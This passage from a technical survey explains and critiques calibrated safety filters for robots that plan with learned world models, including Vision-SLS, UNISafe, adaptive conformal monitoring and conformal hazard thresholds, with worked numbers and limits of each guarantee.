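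On a Franka arm, a safety filter trained against the worst disturbance in this set cut the failure rate from 44% to 13%. This result supports planning for calibrated errors on a real robot. However, the filter learned its value function by reinforcement learning, so it has no guarantee equivalent to the tube theorem.

### Planning on the physical state instead

Leeman, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *VISION-SLS*, also plan from images with system level synthesis, but their tubes contain physical states such as positions and speeds. They assume that the engineer knows the equations of motion $f$ and, for training, has images labeled with the true state. A network on top of DINOv2 features compresses each image to a few numbers $p(y)$, which should match a linear function of the true state:

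$$p(y)=Cx+\text{error},\qquad \|\text{error}\|_\infty\le b(x).$$

The bound $b(x)$ depends on the state because some views are less informative than others. The tightened constraint then has two sums, one for motion errors and one for perception errors.

| | SLS² | Vision-SLS |
|---|---|---|
| The plan consists of | Latent states | Physical states |
| Equations of motion | Learned | Known |
| Safety limit | Learned classifier | Stated in physical units |
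| Training needs true states | No, except to label violations | Yes |

Leeman and colleagues prove a stronger result under these assumptions. If the error bounds hold, the true system satisfies its constraints throughout the plan. The tube is checked against the obstacle directly, without a classifier. Two physical states can still produce the same image, but the robot's uncertainty about $x$ then widens the tube, whereas a latent tube may not change. For example, the learned $C$ for a simulated car ignores speed, but the controller can still account for speed by using all earlier images and the known dynamics.

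The planner can also choose a route with better views. In a simulated parking lot where something blocked part of the overhead camera's view, the car drove around the hidden area to keep its tube narrow. It violated a constraint in 1.6% of 750 runs, compared with 6.53% for a controller that planned as if perception were perfect and 55.87% for one that sought better views but kept no margin.

If the bounds always held, the first figure would be zero. Leeman and colleagues fitted $b(x)$ to measured errors and allowed some outliers, so it covered 91.4% of new test states with 50 calibration points and 99% with 500. At 99% coverage per image, up to 30% of 30-step runs could include at least one error beyond the bound. Most such errors do no harm, because the other errors are rarely at their worst at the same time. The theorem also includes a margin for linearization error, but their implementation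 omits this margin.

A real TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, stayed inside the tubes and avoided the furniture in all three runs through an office. Its training set had 1,096 images labeled with the robot's state. Such labels are practical to collect for a wheeled robot on a flat floor, but for the candy bag, neither the labels nor the equations of motion are available. Leeman and colleagues list learned dynamics as future work.

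## Watching for wrong predictions while the robot runs

An error bound measured in advance may not hold when conditions differ from those of the calibration runs. Suppose the arm that balances the top-heavy cup picks up a taller one, whose tilt grows by a factor of 2.2 per step instead of 2. The model still multiplies by 1.9, so at 9 degrees its error is 2.7 degrees, three times the old bound. The arm can now recover only from tilts of up to 8.3 degrees, but the margin computed for the old cup allows tilts of up to 8.9 degrees. The certificate still passes every check because the checks use only the model and the old $\gamma$.

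New objects can cause this, as the stiff M&M's bags did for the candy-bag filter, and so can a wet floor or a worn gripper. A planner can also invalidate the bound even when nothing in the room has changed, by choosing actions that lead to states that aren't in the recordings.

### A rollout that jumps out of danger

Wrong predictions are hard to spot from the model alone because they often look normal. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, show this with a simulated car that must avoid a circle and a rectangle. The training data contain no recordings of the car entering the rectangle. When a rollout drives the car into it, the model predicts that the car suddenly jumps to a safe spot. A value function trained on such rollouts learns to treat driving into the rectangle as safe.

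The predicted latent state after the jump resembles the training data, so a detector that checks only that state will miss the error. It has to judge the transition, meaning the state before the jump together with the action. In a test with a danger zone that the car had never entered, a filter that used only the likelihood of the latent state classified 44% of the truly unsafe states as safe. Using the likelihood of the state and action together reduced this to 12%, and the measure that Seo and colleagues chose reduced it to 5%.

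### Treating unfamiliar transitions as failures

Their filter, UNISafe, looks for disagreement. Five or ten small networks, which start from different random weights, learn from the same recordings to predict the next latent state. Where data are plentiful, they arrive at similar predictions. Where data are missing, nothing forces them to agree. Each network $k$ predicts a distribution $p_k$ with a mean and a spread, and the disagreement about taking action $a$ in latent state $z$ is

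$$u(z,a)=H\Big(\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K p_k\Big)-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K H(p_k),$$

where $H$ is a form of entropy that has an exact formula for Gaussian predictions. The subtraction removes the randomness that every network expects, such as sensor noise, and leaves the part on which they differ. For two networks with the same spread $\sigma$ and means a distance $d$ apart, the formula reduces to

$$u=\ln\frac{2}{1+e^{-d^2/4\sigma^2}} .$$

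If the networks' predicted means are 0.2 apart, $u$ is 0.38 when each network predicts a spread of 0.1, but only 0.03 when each predicts 0.4. In the second case the networks all predict a noisy outcome, and more data would not reduce that noise.

Seo and colleagues set the threshold $u_{\max}$ by conformal calibration on whole recordings. For the hardware test, they took the 90% quantile of $u$ within each of 30 recordings and used the 28th smallest of these values as the threshold. Then, with probability at least 90%, at least 90% of the transitions in a new recording from the same source stay below the threshold. This limits false alarms, but it does not bound the share of unfamiliar transitions that the threshold catches, because nobody has recordings of those to calibrate with.

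The last step joins the disagreement to the latent state and redefines failure. The new margin is

$$\tilde\ell(z,u)=\min\{\ell_\mu(z),\ \kappa\,(u_{\max}-u)\},\qquad \kappa>0,$$

which is negative if the classifier detects a failure or if the transition that led here was too unfamiliar. The safety Bellman equation then works as before. Since the value is the smallest margin along the way, the car's jump out of the rectangle no longer helps it. The jump itself has a negative margin, and the safe state that follows can't cancel it. The filter also learns to turn away early, while the robot can still avoid the places where its model is unreliable.

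### Cars, blocks and a Jenga tower

For one car test, the training data had 1,000 expert recordings that never entered a state from which a collision was unavoidable, and 50 random ones. A latent filter without the uncertainty term classified 30% of unsafe states as safe, compared with 5% for UNISafe. Of the 181 starts in which the car faced the obstacle, UNISafe's backup policy kept the car safe in 82% and the other filter's in 63%. Across all of the roughly 10,000 safe starts, the rates were about equal, at 97% and 98%. UNISafe's advantage also disappeared once the data included 500 random recordings, so UNISafe mainly makes up for a lack of dangerous examples in the training data.

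In the car test, UNISafe had help that a real robot would lack. Seo and colleagues used the car's true position to switch off the uncertainty penalty outside the mapped area, where the car is safe but the model has no data. Without this correction, the filter would have penalized successful escapes.

In a second simulation, an arm pulls the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. Each row of the table covers 1,000 random starts:

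| Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Unfinished | Steps overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent filter without uncertainty | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe, without separating out noise | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

Without the subtraction in the formula, the filter counts ordinary noise as ignorance. That version (bottom row) is about as safe, but it leaves more than a quarter of the runs unfinished. When the blocks' size, weight and friction varied, UNISafe still cut failures from 52% to 22%, while the filter without uncertainty cut them only to 49%.

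The hardware test used a Franka arm and a Jenga tower, with 720 recordings for training. Seo and colleagues replayed the actions of 50 attempts that had brought the tower down and let each filter intervene. The tower fell in 8% of replays with UNISafe and in 82% with the filter that didn't account for uncertainty, even though they had given that filter a stricter threshold to make the comparison fair. All 50 replays were of failed attempts, so the test didn't measure how often UNISafe would interrupt a successful one.

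### When the networks agree on a wrong prediction

Disagreement is a reliable sign of the model's uncertainty for a single step but a poor one for a long rollout. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) tracked the disagreement among five networks during 50-step rollouts of Dreamer models on four simulated tasks. When rollouts started from unfamiliar states, disagreement began high but soon fell to the level seen from familiar states, while the error in the predicted body positions kept growing. The rollouts had drifted toward parts of the latent space with plenty of training data, a slower version of the car's jump. Their predicted rewards were also higher than the same actions earned in the simulator. UNISafe is partly protected against this because a single step above the threshold makes the value negative, but it would still miss a drift in which every step stays below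 the threshold.

Networks trained on the same recordings can also make the same wrong prediction. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, trained a world model on 1,500 recordings of a simulated car and then added a slippery zone in which the car moves 1.5 times as fast. The networks had all learned the normal speed, so they predicted the same wrong next position. Their disagreement was no higher inside the zone than outside it, and it stayed below UNISafe's threshold until the car hit the obstacle.

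### Comparing each prediction with the next observation

The car's own camera images contained the missing evidence, because they showed it further along than the model had predicted. Cao and Bansal use this directly. At every step, their filter encodes the new observation into $z_t$, compares it with the earlier prediction $\hat z_t$, and stores the error

$$e_t=\|z_t-\hat z_t\| .$$

From the stored errors it computes a radius $q_{t+1}$ for the next prediction. It then judges the proposed action by the worst safety value within that radius:

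$$\bar V(\hat z_{t+1})=\min_{\|z-\hat z_{t+1}\|\le q_{t+1}} V(z) .$$

If $\bar V$ is too low, the backup policy takes over. For the original cup, suppose the model predicts a tilt of 9 degrees and the radius is 1.5, so the set runs from 7.5 to 10.5 degrees. A cup tilted beyond 10 degrees will spill whatever the arm does, so the worst value is negative and the filter rejects the action. With a radius of 0.5, the filter would have allowed it. This is the margin $L\gamma$ again, except that the radius follows the errors the robot is actually making, and the filter searches for the worst nearby value instead of assuming the steepest slope everywhere.

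The radius comes from adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, developed for data whose source changes over time. Let $\delta$ be the share of errors that may exceed the radius. The method keeps a working value $\delta_t$, uses the $(1-\delta_t)$ quantile of past errors as the radius, and updates

$$\delta_{t+1}=\delta_t+\lambda\,(\delta-\text{err}_t),$$

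where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is a step size. Cao and Bansal set $\delta=0.2$ and $\lambda=0.05$. A miss therefore lowers $\delta_t$ by 0.04, which widens the next radius, and a hit raises it by 0.01. Four hits offset one miss, which is the target rate of one in five. After five misses in a row, $\delta_t$ falls from 0.2 to 0 and the radius becomes infinite.

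While the radius is infinite, the filter would reject every action, because some latent vector always has a very bad value. Cao and Bansal therefore cap the radius at $q_{\max}$, which they calibrate on whole recordings as Seo and colleagues do. The filter starts at this cap and shrinks the radius as it collects errors. The cap keeps the search near plausible states, but it doesn't fully resolve Seo and Bajcsy's objection that a nearby latent vector may be physically impossible.

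In the slippery zone, the prediction error rose sharply as soon as the car sped up. The radius grew, the worst value fell, and the backup policy steered the car away in time.

### A long-run average

Gibbs and Candès prove that after $T$ steps the share of misses satisfies

$$\Big|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T \text{err}_t-\delta\Big|\ \le\ \frac{\max\{\delta_1,1-\delta_1\}+\lambda}{\lambda\,T} .$$

The proof relies on $\delta_t$ always staying between $-\lambda$ and $1+\lambda$. If $\delta_t$ drops below zero, the radius is infinite, so the next error can't be a miss and $\delta_t$ rises again. If it goes above 1, the next error must be a miss and $\delta_t$ falls. Adding up all the updates gives $\delta_{T+1}=\delta_1+\lambda\,(T\delta-\text{number of misses})$, and since the left side is bounded, the number of misses must stay close to $T\delta$. The proof assumes nothing about where the errors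 come from, not even exchangeability, which makes it attractive for a robot whose surroundings change.

But it guarantees only an average over time. With Cao and Bansal's settings, the right-hand side is $17/T$. After 100 steps, up to 37% of errors may have exceeded the radius, and during the first 21 steps, all of them may. A larger $\lambda$ shortens this period but makes the radius fluctuate more.

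Even if the average miss rate exactly meets its target, the bound doesn't limit the probability of failure at the step where the robot decides whether to tip the bag. If a lift takes 200 steps and the candy can fall out during only five of them, the radius can be too small at all five while the overall miss rate is 2.5%. A rule that ignored the data and used an infinite radius at four of every five steps and a zero radius at the fifth would also reach the 20% target.

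The cap weakens the guarantee further, because the radius stays at $q_{\max}$ even when $\delta_t$ requires a larger one, and the error can then exceed it. Cao and Bansal prove a combined bound for new runs that are exchangeable with the calibration runs. With the values from their hardware test, the bound is that the error exceeds the radius in at most a fraction $0.45 + 17/T$ of steps, with probability at least 75%. They acknowledge that the filter's interventions can break exchangeability if the calibration runs contain no recoveries. The evidence for their filter therefore comes from its experiments.

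### Throwing a tomato

In a hardware test, a Franka arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a trash can. Cao and Bansal replayed 20 failed and 20 successful throws with each of four filters under three conditions, 480 runs in all. Under normal conditions, all four filters rescued many of the throws that would otherwise have missed. When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, only Cao and Bansal's filter and UNISafe still rescued most of them. When the world model received images that were ten steps old (about two thirds of a second), the best of the other filters rescued only half as many throws as Cao and Bansal's. Their filter's search for the worst value raised the computing time per step from about 18 to 40 milliseconds, still within the 67 milliseconds available.

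In simulation, an arm had to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. When Cao and Bansal changed the model's time scale or delayed its images, UNISafe had the fewest failures. But it often stalled, because it classified many ordinary contacts as unfamiliar and kept handing control to the backup policy. Cao and Bansal's filter failed more often but completed the most runs. The choice between the two depends on how bad a stalled robot is compared with a broken vase. Unlike observed error, disagreement is available before the robot acts. A filter could use both signals, though Cao and Bansal only tested them against each other.

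### Adapting the threshold to the value function's errors

Adaptive calibration can also track a different error. In ACoFi, the filter that Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, introduced, the score is the amount by which the critic overestimated safety:

$$\max\{Q(z_t,a_t)-R_t,\ 0\},$$

where $R_t$ is the right-hand side of the discounted Bellman equation, computed from the next observation. If the critic gave an action 0.5 and the next observation supports only 0.3, the score is 0.2. A quantile of past scores, updated by the same rule, is then added to the filter's threshold. This ignores prediction errors that don't affect the estimated safety, such as a changed tablecloth, whereas the distance $e_t$ counts every error in the latent state.

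Its weakness is that $R_t$ also comes from the learned value function. In the slippery zone the score stayed at zero for several steps, and the car crashed. The value function had learned from rollouts at normal speed, so it rated each new position as if the car could still turn away in time.

Huriot and colleagues tested ACoFi on a harder driving task from a standard benchmark, with 25 runs of 1,000 steps per setting. Without a filter, the car spent 287 steps per run in states counted as unsafe. A fixed threshold reduced this to 140, and ACoFi with a 10% target reduced it to 20. These figures count states to which the learned value function gave a low value, not collisions. Both filters also reduced the number of goals the car reached per run, from 5.9 to 1.2 with the fixed threshold and 0.8 with ACoFi. Huriot and colleagues describe the result as a soft guarantee that doesn't certify the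 backup policy.

### Predicting and reducing the model's errors

If wrong predictions come mostly from gaps in the data, an engineer could find the gaps and fill them. Hansen and Wang, in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, tested this with a 350-million-parameter world model across 200 simulated tasks. They distinguish three kinds of error. The encoder and decoder may turn an unfamiliar scene into a familiar one, for example by redrawing a new maze with the walls of an old one. The latent dynamics may produce predictions that don't depend on the action. A long rollout may include an impossible event, such as a ball that reappears in play after a point in Pong.

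They use three warning signs, none of which needs labels or extra training:

- how much a predicted latent state changes when the model decodes it into an image and encodes that image again
- how much the prediction shifts during the last stages of its computation
- how much predictions differ between random seeds

Across 9,000 held-out sequences, each sign had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with rollout quality, after correction for the amount of motion in the scene. Hansen and Wang compared sequences with one another, while Berger and colleagues followed the error as a single rollout got longer, so the two results can differ without conflicting. A correlation of 0.8 is useful for deciding which data to collect, but some bad predictions could still have low warning scores, and those are the ones that matter for a safety filter.

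More data improved the model's results on ten new tasks. At first, its predicted videos were 12.4 decibels worse than repeating the last frame. The researchers then collected 50 runs per task, choosing actions for which the first warning sign was high, and retrained the model. Its videos became 3.0 decibels better than the repeated frame, and its planning score rose from 0.28 to 0.33, compared with 0.36 using data from experts or human players.

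Most of the improvement depended on retraining the encoder. With data from random actions, retraining only the latent dynamics left the videos 11.3 decibels worse than the repeated frame, while retraining the encoder as well made them 2.7 decibels better. If the robot has a safety filter, retraining the encoder means the engineer has to redo the value function, the thresholds and the error bounds. The method also has the robot try actions whose outcomes the model can't predict. This is harmless in a simulator, but someone has to make the exploration safe before a real arm tries it with an open bag of candy.

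*MEND* (2026) tries to repair predictions while the robot runs. Its latent state is a grid in which each cell describes one patch of the image, and the method finds suspicious cells and moves them toward values typical of valid states. This may remove visible nonsense, but it carries a safety risk because a typical state isn't necessarily the true one, as with the car that jumped out of the rectangle and still ended up in a valid state.

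### What arrives too late, and what never arrives

The robot can observe a prediction error only after it has acted. If the taller cup is tilted 5 degrees and the task policy proposes a correction of only 1.5, the model predicts a tilt of $1.9\cdot5-1.5=8$ degrees. Adding the radius of 0.9 from the old cup gives a worst case of 8.9, which the filter classifies as recoverable. The real tilt becomes $2.2\cdot5-1.5=9.5$ degrees. The error is visible in the next image, and the filter applies full correction, but the tilt still grows to 10.9, 14, 20.8 and 35.7 degrees. The robot gets its first evidence that the cup is different from the same step that makes the spill unavoidable. Starting with a large radius, as Cao and Bansal do, reduces this risk only if the cap is large enough for the new object.

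Other dangers never produce a prediction error. If the encoder drops a quantity that safety depends on, predictions can stay perfect while the robot fails, and no monitor of latent states and actions can detect it. Mootz and colleagues compare three places to use safety labels: in a classifier on top of the frozen latent state, in the world model's training loss, or in a separate encoder trained only on the labels. The classifier can't recover anything the encoder has dropped, but the other two methods can if the images show the danger and someone has labeled it.

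A timely warning also helps only if the backup policy has enough time and strength to recover, and if its actions lead to states that the model predicts well. UNISafe checks the second condition. If even the backup action causes too much disagreement, the robot halts and asks for human help. In the Jenga test, the filter kept working when the target block had a different color, and it halted when the scene looked very different from the training data.

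Halting is a sensible response for an arm next to a Jenga tower, because the tower stays up if nobody touches it. But an arm holding a top-heavy cup will spill it if it stops making corrections. For such a task, the backup policy has to reach a state where the robot can safely stop, such as the cup standing on the table, using predictions that the monitor has just flagged as unreliable.

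## Testing the guarantee against real outcomes

An engineer can also test a filter without trusting the world model by recording the robot's actions, labeling each one by what physically happened next, and counting how many of the bad actions the filter would have accepted. The encoder may have dropped the liquid level, and the dynamics model may predict jumps out of danger, but neither error affects the labels, which depend only on whether the cup actually spilled.

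In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz and colleagues run this test on a simulated ball that a planner pushes through a U-shaped maze. In each episode, a block sits in one of seven places. The encoder receives the ball's position and velocity and two camera frames, but only the frames show the block. Each action consists of five pushes, and if the filter refuses an action, the ball brakes instead.

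### From logged actions to a threshold

The test has five steps:

1. Define failure on the true state, and include what happens once the backup policy takes over. In the maze, a hazard is any action that leads to contact with a wall or the block, either during the five pushes or while the ball brakes afterwards. By the same rule, an action that leaves the top-heavy cup at 12 degrees is a hazard, because the arm can no longer prevent the spill.
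2. Hold out whole episodes, since neighboring steps of one episode are nearly copies of each other. Mootz and colleagues recorded 3,000 episodes of random actions and used 1,600 for training, 400 for choosing settings, 600 for calibration and 400 for the final test.
3. Fix the encoder and the score before looking at the calibration hazards. The score can be any number that the filter computes from the latent state and the action, as long as higher means more dangerous. An engineer who tries ten scores on the calibration data and keeps the best one loses the guarantee. Mootz and colleagues generated the calibration and test episodes only after they had fixed all models and settings.
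4. Set the threshold on the held-out hazards.
5. Run the robot with the filter, because the filter changes which states the robot reaches.

To accept at most a share $\delta$ of hazards, the engineer sorts the scores of the $n$ held-out hazards and takes the $k$-th smallest as the threshold:

$$\tau=s_{(k)},\qquad k=\lfloor \delta(n+1)\rfloor ,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. The filter refuses every action that scores $\tau$ or higher. Mootz and colleagues took one hazard from each calibration episode that contained one, 598 in all. With $\delta=0.02$, $0.02\cdot 599=11.98$, so the threshold is the 11th smallest score.

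Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) had earlier used a similar method in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* to calibrate warning systems for driving and robotic grasping. Their method needs as few as $1/\delta$ data points to limit the rate of missed hazards to $\delta$. For the maze filter, a 2% limit requires at least 49 hazards. The 150 deliberate candy spills would have been enough for a 0.7% limit if Nakamura and colleagues had kept them out of training and checked when the arm could still recover.

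### What the bound covers

Mootz and colleagues prove that the filter accepts a new hazard with probability at most $\delta$:

$$\mathbb P(\text{accept}\mid\text{hazard})\le\delta .$$

This again uses the conformal ranking argument, which requires the new hazard to be exchangeable with the calibration hazards. In the maze, the filter accepts a new hazard only if its score is among the lowest 11 of all 599 (about 1.8%).

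With a valid backup policy, $\delta$ also bounds the probability that the robot leaves the recoverable set in one step. This set contains every state from which braking avoids all contact and leaves the ball somewhere it stays safe. When the filter refuses an action in such a state, the ball begins a braking maneuver that works and can still complete it after that step, so it remains recoverable. It can leave the set only if the filter accepts a hazard. The argument requires deterministic motion and a backup policy that depends only on the current state. In all 2,500 braking runs that Mootz and colleagues checked, the ball came to rest and touched nothing afterwards.

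The proof doesn't depend on how accurate the world model is, or even on how good the score is. Random scores would satisfy the bound too, but the filter would then refuse about 98% of all actions, including the safe ones.

The bound is an average over possible calibration sets, so the miss rate from any one set can exceed it. Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, note that for a fixed score, the coverage from one calibration set follows a Beta distribution. With 598 hazards and the 11th smallest score, this puts the true miss rate between about 0.9% and 3.1% for 95% of calibration sets. With the minimum of 49 hazards, the miss rate averages 2% but exceeds 5% for about one calibration set in twelve.

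### The cost in refused actions

Every encoder gets the same bound on accepted hazards, so encoders differ in how many safe actions the filter refuses. Mootz and colleagues measure this with the overlap, which is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains a hazard. The cells are built from 100 groups of similar latent states and nine groups of similar actions. This grouping is needed because an encoder gives practically every logged image its own latent state, so the log almost never contains two actions from the same fiber.

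For example, take a log of 80 safe actions and 20 hazards in three cells:

| Cell | Safe actions | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 1 |
| C | 10 | 19 |

Cells B and C contain 40 of the 80 safe actions, so the overlap is 0.5. To avoid accepting any logged hazard, a filter that gives one decision per cell must refuse everything in B and C, but it can accept everything in A. The smallest share of safe actions it can refuse is therefore 0.5, and the same calculation works for any log.

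The overlap depends on the size of the cells into which latent states are grouped. For the best encoder in the maze, it is about 0.53 with 50 cells, 0.45 with 100 and 0.37 with 200. It is not a lower limit for the filter that actually runs, because a trained classifier can distinguish actions within a cell and may accept 2% of hazards. The overlap is most useful for comparing encoders under the same grouping.

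### Three encoders and a block

Mootz and colleagues built a filter for each of the three ways to use safety labels: a classifier on the planner's latent state, a world model trained with the labels, and a separate encoder trained only on those labels. All three use $\delta=0.02$.

| | Planner's latent state | World model trained with labels | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 0.96–0.97 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.44–0.46 |
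| Hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Block hazards accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| Scene pairs told apart | 0% | 10% | 86% |
| Goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |

The filter on the planner's latent state met the overall bound but accepted 15.3% of the hazards caused by the block, which it could not observe. An average over all hazards can hide this higher rate. If the block causes one hazard in ten, a filter that accepts 15.3% of those and 0.3% of the others accepts 1.8% overall.

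The scene pairs show what each encoder dropped. The two scenes in a pair have the same ball position, velocity and action, but the block is in a different place, so the action is hazardous in one scene and safe in the other. In the planner's latent space, the two scenes were typically about a hundred-thousandth as far apart as unrelated scenes. The planner's filter made the same decision for both scenes in all 600 pairs, refusing the action in 484 pairs and accepting it in 116. The block was visible in the images, so the encoder had discarded its position. An engineer can run a similar check on a real robot by photographing the same arm pose with a full cup and with a half-full one, then comparing the two latent states.

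Adding the labels to the world model's training changed little, but this was one training run in one simulated maze, so joint training might still work elsewhere. The refusal rates also depend on more than the information in the latent state. When Mootz and colleagues gave the same kind of classifier the full true state, including the block's position, it refused 25.9% of safe actions, more than with the separate encoder. The separate encoder's 20 numbers were apparently easier for a small classifier to use.

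In the closed-loop test, the planner ran 150 episodes with each filter, and the goal was reachable in 109 of them. Without a filter, it reached 72% of the reachable goals, but 48% of all episodes ended in a contact. With the filter on the separate encoder, it reached just as many goals, and contacts fell to about 7% of episodes. The other two filters had fewer contacts, about 4% and 1%, mostly because they stopped the ball before it made much progress, leaving 61% and 68% of the reachable-goal episodes unfinished. The filter on the separate encoder used a classifier trained together with the encoder, not the one in the table, and this classifier rejects 19.4% of safe actions.

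### When a planner chooses the actions

The calibration hazards came from random actions, whereas a planner chooses its actions for a purpose. Mootz and colleagues leave extending the bound to planned actions to future work. The difference could matter a great deal when the filter uses the planner's own latent state, because a planner that can't see the block may steer straight at it. If half of its hazards involve the block instead of one in ten, the filter in the example above accepts about 7.8% of hazards, even with the same filter and maze. With the separate encoder, the rate would rise only to 2.9% even if all the planner's hazards involved the block, assuming the filter misses planned block hazards as often as random ones. Listing the accepted hazards by cause as well as in total is therefore useful.

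In *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, Mittal and Gupta (2026) measured how often a bound on a model's prediction error holds when a robot's movements differ from those used to calibrate it. They used an unmodified DINO-WM model and 192 one-step transitions recorded on a real Franka arm during pushing, picking and folding. They calibrated a 90% bound with samples that favored small arm movements, then tested it on samples that favored large ones, where the model's errors are bigger. Under the strongest shift, the bound held in only 55% of cases.

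Their remedy is to weight each calibration case by how much more often it occurs in operation:

$$w(x,a)=\frac{\text{probability in operation}}{\text{probability in calibration}} .$$

If large movements make up 10% of the calibration data but 50% of the robot's work, each large movement counts five times and each small one about 0.56 times. The threshold is then a quantile of the weighted errors. Weighting raised coverage to 91%. Mittal and Gupta also learned the weights from a classifier that distinguishes calibration inputs from operating inputs, which requires no outcome labels, and coverage was again 91%. The weighting reduced precision, because the 500 weighted cases were equivalent to only about 73 unweighted ones. Capping the weights at five raised that number to 125 but reduced coverage to 84%.

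The shift in this experiment depended on a single number, the size of the movement, which made the weights easy to learn. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that such weights are hard to estimate in high-dimensional spaces, which has held back these methods in practice. Weighting also can't help with situations that never occur in the calibration data. Mittal and Gupta's guarantee covers one prediction step at a time.

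The engineer could instead log the planner's own proposals and recalibrate the threshold on the hazardous ones. The new threshold changes where the planner goes, so she has to either repeat the process or add an allowance for each change of policy, as *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* does.

### From one action to a whole run

The 2% bound on accepted hazards applies to each action, not to a whole episode. An episode in the maze has up to 60 actions, and $60\cdot 0.02=1.2$, so adding up the bounds gives no guarantee for the episode. The sum is smaller if most proposed actions are safe. In the random log, 16.8% of actions were hazards, so the filter would accept a hazard at about 0.34% of steps and in at most about 20% of episodes. This assumes that the planner proposes hazards no more often than they occur in the random log, and that they resemble the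 calibration hazards at every step.

The engineer needs $\delta=1/6000$ and at least 5,999 held-out hazards to bound the failure probability of a 60-step episode at 1% without knowing the share of hazards. The filter would also refuse many more actions at this $\delta$. At $\delta=0.002$, which is twelve times larger, the filter on the planner's latent state already refused 67% of safe actions, and the filter on the separate encoder refused 28%.

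Feldman and colleagues get a bound for whole runs by calibrating on runs. A person watches a robot carry out a fixed policy and stops each run when it first looks unsafe. Only the last state of each stopped run enters the calibration. During operation, the system warns whenever the current state is close enough to one of these error states, and the calibration determines how close. Each unsafe run contains exactly one error state, so the probability that an unsafe run produces no warning is at most the chosen level $\varepsilon$. If the policy becomes unsafe in a share $\beta$ of all runs, then

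$$\mathbb P(\text{unsafe without warning})\le\varepsilon\beta .$$

In one simulation, a quadcopter crashed into obstacles unknown to its planner in 52% of runs. With 25 recorded crashes and $\varepsilon=0.2$, the bound on crashes without warning is 10.4%. The quadcopter had no collisions in 50 test runs with the warning system.

The calibration stays valid when the warning system is running, because the robot follows the original policy until the first warning. But the theorem still holds if that warning comes only at the error state itself. If the person stopped the calibration runs only when candy hit the table, the system may warn only then. The person has to stop each run while the backup policy can still help, or afterwards mark an earlier state where it still could have.

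### Predicting the chance of staying safe

An operator deciding whether to take over may prefer a probability to a yes or no. In *How Safe Am I Given What I See?*, Mao, Sobolewski and Ruchkin (2024) use recent camera images to predict how likely a robot is to be safe a given number of steps later. They treat the robot's controller as fixed. One version of their predictor uses a world model to predict a future image and then classifies that image, while another predicts safety directly from the recent images.

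Neural networks tend to be overconfident, so the researchers correct the predicted probabilities using held-out outcomes. They then sort further held-out cases into bins of similar predictions. In each bin, they draw many random samples and compare the average predicted probability with the share of cases that were actually safe. They use a high quantile of these differences as the bin's error bound. If the bound is 0.06, a prediction of 0.90 becomes an interval from 0.84 to 0.96.

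The successor paper, *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025), adds a physical test with a Donkey Car, a small camera-driven car that has to stay in its lane. The bounds were meant to contain 95% of the calibration errors in new test data.

| System | Errors within the bound | Average bound |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated racing car | 96.2% | 0.092 |
| Simulated cartpole | 96.1% | 0.041 |
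| Donkey Car | 98.5% | 0.063 |

For one single-step predictor on the Donkey Car, the correction cut the average gap between predicted and actual safety from 0.28 to 0.07 when predicting 90 steps ahead. Yes-or-no predictions remained much less reliable. On the racing car, the best world-model version misclassified 18% of unsafe cases as safe at 60 steps and 36% at 180 steps.

These intervals apply to groups of situations, so between 84% and 96% of the situations where the predictor outputs about 0.90 should end safely, but some may be far more dangerous than others. A predictor that always output the overall share of safe cases would be well calibrated but useless for deciding when to intervene. The theorem also covers only further random samples from the same stored data, so the evidence that the bounds hold on new data comes from the experiments.

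The bounds in the 2024 paper were much narrower, at 0.022 for the racing car and 0.0041 for the cartpole. But with 100 sampled differences and a 95% target, the paper's algorithm as printed selects the 49th smallest difference, which supports coverage of only about 49%. The 2025 algorithm selects the 96th smallest.

The two papers also report different results for world models. In the 2024 paper, single-step predictors did better than world models over long horizons, and classifiers that worked directly on the latent state did so poorly that Mao and colleagues suspected the latent state had lost safety information. In the 2025 paper, which used newer architectures, the world-model versions held up better over long horizons, although on the Donkey Car the best predictor of each kind tied at 90 steps. The approach works only if the images show the danger, and labeling more than 10,000 images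 for the Donkey Car took 5 to 10 hours.

### How many runs are enough

The most direct test is to run the complete robot and count failures. If it fails with probability $p$ per run, it completes $n$ independent runs without failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that the engineer can't rule out at 95% confidence makes this probability 5%, which gives

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n} .$$

| Runs, all without failure | Failure rate still possible |
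|---|---|
| 35 | 8.2% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 299 | just under 1% |
| 2,995 | just under 0.1% |

Nath and colleagues report no violations in 35 rope trials and two in 35 cube trials. At 95% confidence, the true failure rate could be as high as 8.2% for the rope and 17% for the cube. The rope trials still support a stronger claim than the theorem, which had a failure budget of 40%. Showing a failure rate below 1% at the same confidence would take 299 trials with no failures, or 473 with one.

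Small tests also can't confirm that a calibration met its target. In the rice test from *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, the robot spilled in 7 of 50 trials, or 14%, against a target of 12%. The 95% interval runs from 6% to 27%, so the true rate could be anywhere from half the target to more than twice the target.

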